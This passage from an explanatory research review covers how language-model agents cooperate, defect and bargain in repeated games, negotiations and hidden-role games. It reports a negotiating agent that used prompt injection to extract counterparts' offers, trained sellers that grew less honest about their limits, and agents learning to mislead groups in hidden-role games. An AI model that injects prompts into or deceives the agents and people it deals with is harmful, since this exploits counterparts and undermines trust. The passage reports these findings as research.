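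Piche and colleagues then trained a new agent purely on its own payoff against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. The same training method had produced greed everywhere else, but this agent learned to cooperate because its partner punished greed and rewarded cooperation.

### How reliable is the remedy?

Two further changes to the training turned out to matter. In half of their games, the agents played against stored earlier versions of themselves, which the researchers call the agent buffer. The group baseline is the comparison in the third training step between games with the same random draws. The researchers removed one component at a time and measured the average points per round in self-play:

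| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without agent buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the added term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only removing the added term led to greed in all three games. The agent buffer made a large difference in Split No-Comm, and the group baseline did in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free conversation make the results of any single game noisier.

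Even with the full method, two of the eight runs in each splitting game settled at the greedy payoff. If those two runs earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the reported average of 41.6 is not typical of either group. The researchers link these failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model assigned to its text when playing and those the training software used. The mismatch led to bad updates and eventually to answers in the wrong format.

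The method also failed on Olmo 3 7B. When Piche and colleagues applied it with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed text. They did not tune the settings for Olmo, and doing so may improve the results, since even with Qwen the three games needed different values of β. When β is too high, an agent can increase the added term by making its own advantages negative, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

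### Do other experiments agree?

Other experiments that train language models on their own payoff have mostly had similar results. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of Gemma-2-2b models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and all five runs ended in mutual defection. They also trained pairs on the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. In 90 percent of runs both models settled for hare, so training models on their own payoff can miss a good outcome even when neither would gain by abandoning a joint stag hunt.

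Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, found that a Gemma model of the same size learned to defect even against tit-for-tat, where defecting loses points in the long run. One possible reason is that standard tools for training language models treat each response as a separate episode with an immediate reward, as Garcia Segura and colleagues note. A model rewarded only for its current move cannot learn that retaliation follows. The model cooperated when it was trained on the two players' summed payoffs, and this training could partly undo earlier selfish training.

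Simple agents that aren't language models can show the same pattern. In *GRPO-GCC* (2025), agents trained with ordinary GRPO all ended up defecting in a public goods game, while those trained with an older learning method settled at about 41 percent cooperation.

When a buyer and a seller make a deal, the price determines how they split the gain. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B to haggle over groceries. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller had a lower minimum, and neither earned anything without a deal. Training only the buyer cut the average price by about 45 percent of the gap between the two limits. The buyer's overall gain was smaller, at 34 to 37 percent, apparently because more negotiations ended without a deal. One version of the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money by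 trading.

When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a single model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals than the untrained model, and the total gain fell by as much as 14 percent of what was available. The trained sellers also became less honest about their limits, according to an AI judge, although nothing in the reward concerned deception. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, learned to extract more than twice as much from negotiations as GPT-5.4 did. This result measures individual success, and a bigger share for one side need not change the total.

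Apart from that negotiator, the language models in these experiments have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the bargaining study turned off written reasoning. Leading models are much larger and might retaliate more consistently before this training begins, which would give it a better starting point. Still, the results are consistent across model families and algorithms, so greed is the most likely outcome when similar learners train only on their own payoff.

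### When own-payoff training leads to cooperation

An agent that takes its partner's learning into account can still be selfish. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one agent a summary of all earlier rounds and trained it to maximize its total payoff over a period in which its partner learned five times. In the prisoner's dilemma, this "shaper" led its partner to cooperate while it defected, and earned 3.96 points a round to the partner's 0.10. Their combined payoff was twice that of two ordinary learners, who defected on each other, but the partner was far worse off than an ordinary learner. In the Stag Hunt, the same method raised both players' payoffs to 3.96. The shaper pursues its own goal in both games, but in the Stag Hunt that goal also benefits the partner.

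Training against varied partners can also lead to cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained sequence models, a class that includes language models, against a mixture of other learners and simple players with fixed strategies. The models learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but without this mixture they fell into mutual defection.

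To do well against a varied set of partners, an agent must learn to recognize during a game whom it is facing and adjust its play. That makes it vulnerable to extortion, because a partner can cooperate just enough to keep it cooperating on unequal terms. When two extorting agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Piche and colleagues' agent buffer did not lead to cooperation on its own, perhaps because earlier versions of one model are too much alike.

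*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) uses a mathematical model of simple learners playing repeated games. In this model, differences in how fast individuals learn can determine whether a population ends in constant defection or in nearly the best possible cooperation.

### Does cooperative training carry over to new situations?

Rewarding a team for its joint result does not reliably make its members cooperate in other settings. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run small organizations. One copy acted as chief executive and hired up to eight others as specialists, and all of them learned from the same team reward. The researchers tested the model at several stages of training in games it had not trained on. In a public goods game, contributions stayed high only when agents could punish one another.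 In an eight-player Stag Hunt, where at least six had to choose stag for the hunt to succeed, agents became less willing to try for stag as training went on. After one failed hunt, they justified choosing hare by the risk that too few others would join, rather than by self-interest.

One reason may be that a shared reward gives an agent no practice at resisting the temptation to put its own payoff first. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that a shared reward removes the conflict that makes cooperation difficult, and that researchers should train agents in mixed-motive games as well as test them there.

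The choice of game seems to matter. *Pedagogical Games* describes a language model that was trained with explicitly moral rewards on purely numerical games and then took up to 35 percent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. The benefit appeared after training on repeated public goods games whose difficulty suited the model's ability, but not after training on two-player reciprocity games, which most of the experiments on individual reward have used.

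## When do the most cooperative agents also earn the most?

Cooperative agents can earn the most when they meet the same partners many times and stop cooperating with those who defect. Piche and colleagues' models learned to act greedily partly because their partners did not retaliate reliably. In computer tournaments around 1980, many programs did retaliate, and a cooperative program came first.

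### How tit-for-tat finished first without winning a match

For *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) invited game theorists to submit programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were the same as in Piche and colleagues' version (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). Fourteen programs and one that moved at random each played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of themselves. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, scored the most points.

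Tit-for-tat succeeded without outscoring a single opponent, and it can never outscore one. A player gains 5 points on its opponent by defecting alone, and the gap doesn't change when both defect. The final gap is therefore 5 points times the difference in their number of defections. Tit-for-tat returns each defection one round later, so it can't return one made in the last round. It therefore either ties or loses by 5 points.

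*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) gives the original tournament scores. Tit-for-tat averaged 504 points a match, where constant mutual cooperation would earn 600. The programs Feld and Joss each outscored at least ten of their 14 opponents but finished eleventh and twelfth on points. Joss beat tit-for-tat by 230 to 225, but both earned less than half of what mutual cooperation would have given them. Axelrod's explanation in *The Evolution of Cooperation* is that reciprocity succeeds "by eliciting cooperation from others, not by defeating them". In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, those that won more matches tended to collect fewer points.

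Long matches let reciprocity spread from a small start. Suppose a large population contains only tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors, who meet at random for 200 rounds. Against a defector, a tit-for-tat player earns 199 points, one fewer than another defector would. Against another tit-for-tat player it earns 600, while a defector would earn 204. Tit-for-tat players therefore earn more on average once they make up more than about 1 in 400 of the population. That threshold rises to 1 in 17 for ten-round matches and a third for three-round matches, and in two-round matches tit-for-tat players never earn more than defectors.

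Axelrod ran a second tournament with 63 programs and did not reveal how long the matches would last. Tit-for-tat won again. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the reruns.

Tit-for-tat's first place depended on the tournament's format. Rapoport and colleagues divided the first tournament's programs into three groups of five in every possible way and matched the group winners in a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11 percent of these contests. Eight programs that Axelrod called "nice", because they avoided defecting first, together won 99.7 percent. The two most successful, with 30 and 25 percent, apparently cooperated with tit-for-tat until the last two rounds and then defected. Cooperation was a good general policy among these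 programs, but the two that did best stopped cooperating when it was too late for opponents to respond.

When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1 percent chance of flipping by accident, tit-for-tat lost its lead to a program that cooperated in 61 percent of rounds, slightly below the average of 65 percent. In a field of 272 strategies without such errors, a strategy that researchers had trained by computer won. It cooperated 76 percent of the time, above the average of 63 percent. The leading strategies generally cooperated with one another and apparently exploited weaker ones.

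*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* describes an Axelrod-style tournament in which language models played against 240 classical strategies and matched or beat the best of them. The models had much the same habits that Axelrod had recommended, including retaliation and a tendency not to defect first.

### Which attitude spreads?

A tournament shows which agent earns the most against a fixed set of opponents. If people copy successful agents, the opponents change, and a strategy that profits from weak opponents may run out of them. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* by asking ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain English, and ChatGPT-4o turned them into code.

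The researchers repeated this with three kinds of prompt. The default prompt explained the game, the prose prompt described a comparable real-life situation such as a trade negotiation, and the refine prompt had the model criticize and rewrite its first draft. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds.

To find out which attitude would take over, they used a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a population of fixed size. Theirs had 12 agents and worked as follows:

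1. Every agent plays every other agent, using a randomly chosen strategy of its own attitude in each match.
2. The program adds up each agent's points.
3. It picks one agent to copy. An agent with twice as many points is twice as likely to be picked.
4. The copy replaces an agent picked at random, regardless of points.
5. The steps repeat until all 12 agents have the same attitude.

If attitude made no difference to earnings, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its share of the starting population.

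Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows what Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies earned per round with the default prompt.

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive strategy earns** | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| **Cooperative strategy earns** | 1.89 | 2.98 |

Aggressive and cooperative strategies both earn about 1.89 when they play each other. Each side cooperates in about 30 percent of those rounds, and the payoffs imply that they almost never cooperate in the same round. Some pairs probably take turns exploiting each other while others settle into mutual defection. But cooperative strategies earn almost three times as much among themselves as aggressive strategies do among themselves.

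Suppose the population has six agents of each attitude. An aggressive agent meets five aggressive and six cooperative agents, and earns a total of 16.4 points per round across those matches. A cooperative agent earns 26.3. The next agent to be copied therefore has a 62 percent chance of being cooperative, while the one replaced is equally likely to have either attitude. The advantage also holds at the extremes. A single cooperative agent among 11 aggressive ones earns 20.8 points, while each of the others earns 11.9, because it gets 1.89 per round against an aggressive agent and they get only 1.00 against one another.

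With these payoffs, an agent earns more by being cooperative, whatever attitude the others have. Because the cooperative strategies retaliate, choosing an attitude is no longer a social dilemma, even though each round still is. Selection then also raises group welfare, since agents earn 2.98 points each per round in an all-cooperative population and 1.00 in an all-aggressive one.

When runs started with four agents of each attitude, cooperative agents won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. In the Claude example, one of the two exceptions, cooperative and neutral agents each won about 49 percent of the 500 runs, with neutral agents ahead by four runs. The models' neutral strategies cooperate almost as much as their cooperative ones, so the aggressive win rate is more informative. Aggressive agents won 2 to 27 percent of runs, below their 33 percent share of the starting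 agents. Willis and colleagues had found 4 to 19 percent for the two older models.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found a similar result mathematically in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They studied strategies that extort their partners and "generous" ones that forgive some defections. Extortion fails in evolving populations, but generous strategies can replace any uncooperative strategy of the same mathematical family in all but the smallest populations.

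### Errors, majorities and better aggression

Cooperators lose much of their advantage when moves sometimes go wrong or when most agents start out aggressive. Zúñiga Bolívar tested both, using a 10 percent chance that a player's move flips:

| Starting population | Random errors | Aggressive share at the start | Runs that ended all-aggressive | Combinations, of 12, where aggression won most often |
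|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of each attitude | no | 33% | 2–27% | 0 |
| 4 of each attitude | yes | 33% | 14–40% | 3 |
| 8 aggressive, 2 of each other | no | 67% | 12–65% | 7 |
| 8 aggressive, 2 of each other | yes | 67% | 52–77% | 12 |

Errors hurt strategies that retaliate, because a single slip can set off a series of reprisals between two players who both meant to cooperate. In the default version, the payoff that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned from one another fell from 2.99 without errors to 2.07 with them. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors also hurt by letting a careful aggressor pass for an unlucky cooperator. Without errors, an opponent who breaks a run of cooperation must be trying to gain from it.

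An aggressive majority can sustain itself if aggression earns more than cooperation against aggressive opponents. With the default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 1.81 against one another, while its cooperative strategies earned 1.55 against them. Aggressive agents that began as two thirds of the population took over in 66 percent of runs. In direct matches with cooperative agents, they earned 2.09 to their opponents' 1.55, but a cooperative agent would have earned 3.00 against the same opponents.

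Asking models to refine their strategies mainly helped the aggressive ones. Averaged over all opponents, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 61 percent as much as its cooperative ones with the default prompt and 91 percent as much after refinement. Aggressive takeovers rose from 2 to 23 percent of runs in the balanced population, and from 12 to 59 percent when aggressive agents began as the majority. But the refined aggressive strategies also cooperated far more with one another, earning 2.43 instead of 1.00. This was part of the reason they took over more often, and it meant that each takeover harmed the group less. GPT-5.4 Mini was an exception, because refinement gave it the highest share of cooperative outcomes of any combination, 70 percent.

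*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a follow-up study with four Chinese models, gives firmer evidence for the low rate of aggressive takeovers than for the number of cooperative wins. The study used a single model, GPT-5.4 Mini, to convert every strategy into code, so that differences in coding skill could not affect the comparison. Aggression never won most often in a balanced population without errors. Cooperative agents won most often in six of 12 combinations, but in nine when a different model recoded about a tenth of the strategies. This recoding changed the share of aggressive takeovers by at most 4 percentage points.

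These experiments don't contradict the finding that training an agent on its own payoff usually makes it greedy. Selection in the experiments was limited to three attitudes that the researchers supplied, whereas training can produce small, profitable departures from cooperation, such as the late defections in Axelrod's first tournament. The matches also had only two players, so retaliation affected only the defector. In larger groups, it also harms cooperators.

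Whether the most cooperative agents earn the most also depends on who plays whom. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes a simulation in which 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on various networks while their prompts evolved over 100 generations. In most networks, agents that cooperated more tended to earn more. The exceptions were networks where every agent was connected to every other and networks where all connections ran through one central agent.

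### Cooperation among strangers

Tit-for-tat needs repeated meetings with the same partner. Reputation can support cooperation even between strangers who will not meet again, if people help those who have helped others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

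The experiment used a donor game in which twelve agents start with 10 units each and form random pairs in each of 12 rounds. One agent in each pair decides how much to give up, and the other receives twice that amount. No two agents meet again, so the recipient can never repay the donor. The donor sees what share of its holdings the recipient gave away when it was last a donor. It also sees what the agent who received from the recipient in that round had given before, and so on, up to three steps back. The agents were instructed to maximize their own final units.

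After each game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own modified strategies. This continued for ten generations, and the researchers ran the experiment five times with each model.

If nobody donated anything, everyone would finish with 10 units, and if everyone always donated everything, the average would be 30,720. The most successful Claude societies reached thousands of units and the best Gemini ones hundreds, while GPT-4o societies stayed in the tens and declined in all five runs. Cooperation among Claude agents grew in the three runs whose first generation gave away at least 50 percent on average, but did not develop in the two that began at 44 and 47 percent.

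In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. Claude societies became richer on average, although their agents punished recipients in only 0.06 percent of encounters. Gemini agents punished recipients in 14 percent of encounters and became much poorer.

Part of Claude's improvement may not have come from generous agents earning more. Each new agent rewrites a survivor's strategy instead of copying it, so a model that tends to make any strategy a little more generous would raise donations even if survival were random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility. In the best run of each model, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. More generous agents were also more likely to survive in six generations of the Claude run and two of the GPT-4o run,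 so selection may have contributed, but the design can't show how much.

A comparison group without selection would help separate the two effects. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the donor game in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They included such a group in their own experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the prompts of agents that solved arithmetic problems. When wrong answers cost money and bankrupt agents dropped out, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. When agents dropped out at random, it still rose from 38 to 67 percent. The second increase could be chance, since there were only ten runs, but it is large enough that a rise in donations alone is weak evidence of selection.

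## Do negotiators who claim more leave the group with less?

Negotiators who push for a larger share leave the group with less if the pressure makes deals fail or prevents trades that would help both sides. A higher price alone doesn't reduce the group's total, because the buyer loses exactly what the seller gains. Negotiation researchers therefore distinguish claiming value (taking a larger share of the total) from creating value (finding trades that make the total larger).

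*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a test in which two language model agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent gets 2 points for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B. The second agent's values are reversed, and neither gets any points without a deal. The paper proposes this test because the outcome that looks fairest, splitting each good in half, wastes a quarter of the points the agents could earn between them.

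| Deal | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each good split in half | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| First takes all of A, second takes all of B | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| First takes 70 units of each good | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| First takes all of A and 10 units of B | 210 | 180 | 390 |

If the first agent insists on 70 units of each good and gets them, it earns 10 points more than it would by trading A for B, and its partner earns 110 fewer. Suppose partners walk away from this demand in 3 of 10 negotiations but reject the trade in 1 of 10. The hard bargainer then averages 147 points, while an agent that proposes the trade averages 180. The two agents' combined average is 210 points with the hard bargainer and 360 with the trader. The hard bargainer would average more than the trader only if at least 86 percent of its negotiations ended in a deal.

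Most of the group's loss comes from how the agent claims its extra points. It could get the same 210 by taking all of A and 10 units of B, which would leave its partner with 180. The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split wasted value in a similar way, by sharing coins equally when the coins were worth ten times as much to one player as to the other.

### When failed deals are worth the risk

A negotiator can also profit from demands that often fail. Suppose an item is worth 100 to a buyer, who can make a single offer. The seller has a private minimum that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, so an offer of 50 succeeds half the time. These are the average gains, counting failed deals as zero:

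| Offer | Deals reached | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25% | 18.8 | 3.1 | 21.9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25.0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 75 | 75% | 18.8 | 28.1 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The buyer gains the most by offering 50, although half the negotiations then fail and the total gain is a quarter below its maximum. An agent that learned to maximize its own gain would settle on this offer. A buyer who bargains even harder and offers 25 leaves both sides with less than an offer of 50 would.

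Better bargaining rules can't fully solve this problem when neither side knows what the item is worth to the other. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites a 1983 proof by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. They showed that, in general, no rules can ensure that every mutually beneficial trade happens while giving both sides a reason to be honest about what the item is worth to them.

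### Warm and dominant negotiators

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) studied about 120,000 negotiations between language model agents. They measured how often agents reached a deal, the share of the value each agent got, and the total value. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for the agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and had every agent negotiate with every other. In one of the three scenarios, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of a chair. The other two, about a tenancy and a job offer, involved several issues, so agents could create value by conceding on one issue in return for a gain on another.

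A second model, GPT-4.5, rated how strongly each prompt emphasized warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on self-interest). The table shows how each trait related to results in the scenarios with several issues.

| | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | more | no significant difference |
| Own points, completed deals only | fewer | more |
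| Total value, completed deals only | no significant difference | less |
| Own points, failed deals included | more | no significant difference |
| Total value, failed deals included | more | no significant difference |

In completed deals, dominant agents took a larger share of a smaller total, like the agent that insists on 70 units of each good. Warm agents accepted worse terms but reached enough extra deals to earn more overall, and the total rose too. Counting only completed deals would make warmth look like a handicap.

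These results are correlations, because people chose how warm or dominant to make their agents. Those who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. The competition also scored agents on how satisfied their counterparts were, which gave people a reason to make their agents warm even if warmth didn't raise earnings. All the agents ran on one small model, and none met a counterpart again with a memory of their earlier dealings.

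The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means placing commands in a model's input that override its instructions. Its messages made other agents reveal what they might offer, and it then pressed them whenever they proposed something worse. Its counterparts' satisfaction was in the bottom 4 percent.

The overall winner prepared a detailed plan before each negotiation and had safeguards against revealing it to its counterparts. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for its counterparts' satisfaction. A negotiator can therefore claim a lot of value while also creating a lot, although these rankings don't measure how many points its counterparts earned.

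### Six parties and five issues

With more than two parties, an agent can take a larger share without blocking a deal, because the others can concede enough to offset its demands. In *LLM-Deliberation* (2023), Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted an exercise for teaching negotiation in which six parties must agree on five issues in a construction project. Each party has a secret score, up to 100, for every possible deal, and a minimum score it needs. The lead party makes an opening proposal, the parties make 24 more in random order, and the lead party makes the final one.

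The five issues allow 720 deals. In the basic version of the game, 55 of them meet the five-party standard for an acceptable deal, and only 12 satisfy all six parties.

By default, the prompt tells each party to cooperate and prioritize reaching a deal. Researchers can instead tell a party to be greedy and maximize its own score, or to act as a saboteur and try to prevent a deal, with or without targeting a particular victim. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues repeated these experiments with two other models, playing 20 games for each combination. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an acceptable deal, with Abdelnabi and colleagues' results for GPT-4 in the last column.

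| Roles | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 55 | 85 | 81 |
| One greedy party, not the leader | 80 | 95 | 57 |
| Greedy leader | 45 | 50 | 27 |
| Two greedy parties, allies of the leader | 95 | 75 | 65 |
| All greedy | 50 | 15 | 26 |
| Saboteur without a particular victim | 90 | 85 | 63 |
| Saboteur with a victim | 70 | 85 | 58 |

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues concluded, as the original study had, that models follow instructions to be greedy or destructive and that the group suffers as a result. A greedy party scored higher than when it cooperated, and a saboteur's victim scored lower. The damage to the group is clearest for Qwen, which reached acceptable deals in 17 of 20 games when all parties cooperated and in only 3 when all were greedy. GPT-4o mini reached only one fewer deal when all parties were greedy.

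A greedy leader lowered the deal rate for all three models, probably because the leader has a veto and makes the final proposal. One greedy party in a weaker position lowered the rate only for GPT-4. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties in the new experiments may have responded by making concessions earlier. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since GPT-4o mini's rise from 55 to 80 percent is a difference of five games.

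Even when all parties cooperated, each of Qwen's 17 acceptable deals left at least one of the six parties below its minimum. The welfare measures that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues added also show that scores can fall as a negotiation goes on. With the small model Phi-3.5-mini, the parties' total score dropped by an average of 5.8 points per round, apparently because the model lost track of the conversation.

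Poor negotiating skill explains some of the bad outcomes that might look like selfishness. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues wrote a simple program in which each party in turn adjusts the current proposal until it meets that party's minimum. In the basic game, 47 percent of the program's runs ended in a deal that satisfied everyone, compared with 33 percent for GPT-4. A version of Llama-70B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 65 percent.

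Carrasco Pollo and colleagues were more critical of using the games to rank models. Mistral-Small reached acceptable deals in 80 percent of basic games but never in another version, where GPT-4 had reached them 86 percent of the time. When they removed various reasoning steps from the prompt, GPT-4o mini's deal rate ranged from 5 to 65 percent, while Qwen's stayed between 80 and 95 percent. They also found errors in the original software. If the leader's final proposal was invalid, the program counted the leader's last valid proposal instead, which inflated the deal rate. Many apparent leaks of secret scores came from formatting mistakes that made the software publish an agent's private notes.

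### Which negotiators would people keep using?

People can replace an agent that negotiates badly, so which agents stay in use depends on how each one does against the others. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, studied this with a "meta-game" in which each side's only move is to choose a model to negotiate for it. The models then divide a set of items that the two sides value differently. From the results, Smithline and colleagues estimated the game's equilibria, which are mixes of models from which neither side would gain by switching.

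Hard bargainers can survive at an equilibrium even though they reduce the total. In the bargain over goods A and B, suppose two traders always get 200 points each. A hard bargainer gets 210 from a deal with a trader, who gets 90, while two hard bargainers never reach a deal and get nothing. If 90 percent of agents are traders, both kinds average 189 points and nobody gains by switching. The average total per negotiation is 378, compared with 400 if everyone traded.

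Smithline and colleagues measured fairness by whether a division is envy-free, meaning that neither side would rather have what the other got. Trading A for B is envy-free because each agent values its own share at 200 and the other's at 100. The 70–30 split is not envy-free, because the second agent values its own share at 90 and the hard bargainer's at 210.

Of nine language model versions, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance of welfare and fairness and were also the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models. In this set, the models that made good deals for both sides also resisted exploitation, as reciprocal strategies did in repeated games. Resisting exploitation differs from surviving, though, since the hard bargainers in the example survive at equilibrium while making the worst deals.

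### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held in 2024, combined bargaining with problems that require collective action. In Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, the organizers describe five kinds of scenario:

- merchants haggle over fruit;
- workers decide whether to strike;
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders;
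- friends choose which pub to visit;
- contestants on a reality show play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so teams could compete only through the instructions and code around it. The final tests used scenarios and partners that the teams had not seen. In some tests, most of the group were copies of the submitted agent, and in others most were different agents.

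Smith and colleagues ranked agents by their own returns, which they justified by designing most scenarios so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding opportunities for mutual gain. The average agent scored only about 43 percent of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organizers' simple baseline. The top agents stood out for their skill at persuasion, and the weakest were poor at discouraging antisocial behavior.

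The eventual winner looked for common ground with the other agents while also considering its own expected profit. Another agent, MegaMind, had led the first stage by switching between several "personalities" to counter its opponents. In the final, played by the five best agents and the baseline, MegaMind had the lowest Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses, but it ranked fourth of six under three other methods.

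The winners probably raised their partners' payoffs too, but the rankings don't measure this directly. The evidence is strongest where copies of an agent made up most of the group, because a high average score for the copies then means most of the group did well. But some of the final scenarios included uncooperative partners and chances to exploit other agents' mistakes, so an agent could have scored points there at others' expense. And because the organizers designed the contest to reward cooperation, it shows which agents can find mutual gains but not whether successful agents would also cooperate where exploitation is rewarded more.

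### Do stronger negotiators enlarge the total?

Leading models are now skilled negotiators. In Zhu, Cui and colleagues' *PieArena* (2026), which uses scenarios from a negotiation course, GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students. Specialized programs can still beat many language models. In the tournament described in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), nine language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with two of the strongest such programs and won none. These results show who negotiates better, but not whether the winner increased the total value or only took a larger share of it.

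In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured individual success and group welfare in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents divided items, bargained over treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. More capable agents raised the joint total and extracted more from weaker agents. Play shifted from fair to exploitative among current leading models. Differences in capability mattered less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games, and giving models more time to reason did not reliably increase their earnings.

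A weaker party can therefore lose even when the total grows. In the bargain over A and B, suppose two equally weak agents split both goods in half and get 150 points each. A more capable agent then replaces the first one and negotiates a trade that gives it all of A and 40 units of B. It gets 240 points and its partner gets 120, so the total rises from 300 to 360 while the partner loses 30 points.

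In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic tested how stronger agents affect real people's trades. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents posted offers, haggled and made deals without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of this market with the same people and goods. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two versions. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees carried out the trades from only one version, in which Opus agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

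In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given a median price of $12.

Each price difference moved money from one person to another, so it didn't change the group's total gain. If both the buyer and the seller switch from Haiku to Opus, their effects on the price nearly cancel out, leaving it about 23 cents higher. The extra deals could have increased the total, but people with Haiku might otherwise have made some of them. To find out, we would need to add up what each buyer and seller gained, but Anthropic reported prices and numbers of deals instead.

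Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they started with higher asking prices. An agent's ability mattered more than how aggressively it was told to bargain, but people had trouble noticing differences in ability. They rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically whichever model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

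## What do hidden-role games show?

Hidden-role games show that language model agents can learn to mislead a group. These games are weak evidence that individual success lowers group welfare, because under their rules one side can win only if the other loses.

In a hidden-role game, a few players secretly work against a majority that must make decisions together. In Werewolf, also called Mafia, the werewolves kill a villager each night, and by day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. In Avalon, players vote on which team to send on each mission, and the evil players try to make the missions fail.

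In *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), five crewmates carried out tasks on a map while two impostors faked tasks and killed crewmates. After someone reported a body or called a meeting, the players talked for three rounds and voted on whom to remove. Crewmates won by finishing the tasks or removing both impostors, and impostors won by outnumbering the crewmates or lasting 50 steps.

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the contest between crewmates and impostors as zero-sum. An impostor that lies well and wins has done what the rules reward. If each member of the winning team scores 1, the total is 5 when the crewmates win and 2 when the impostors win. Better impostors would win more often and so lower the average total, but only because their team is smaller.

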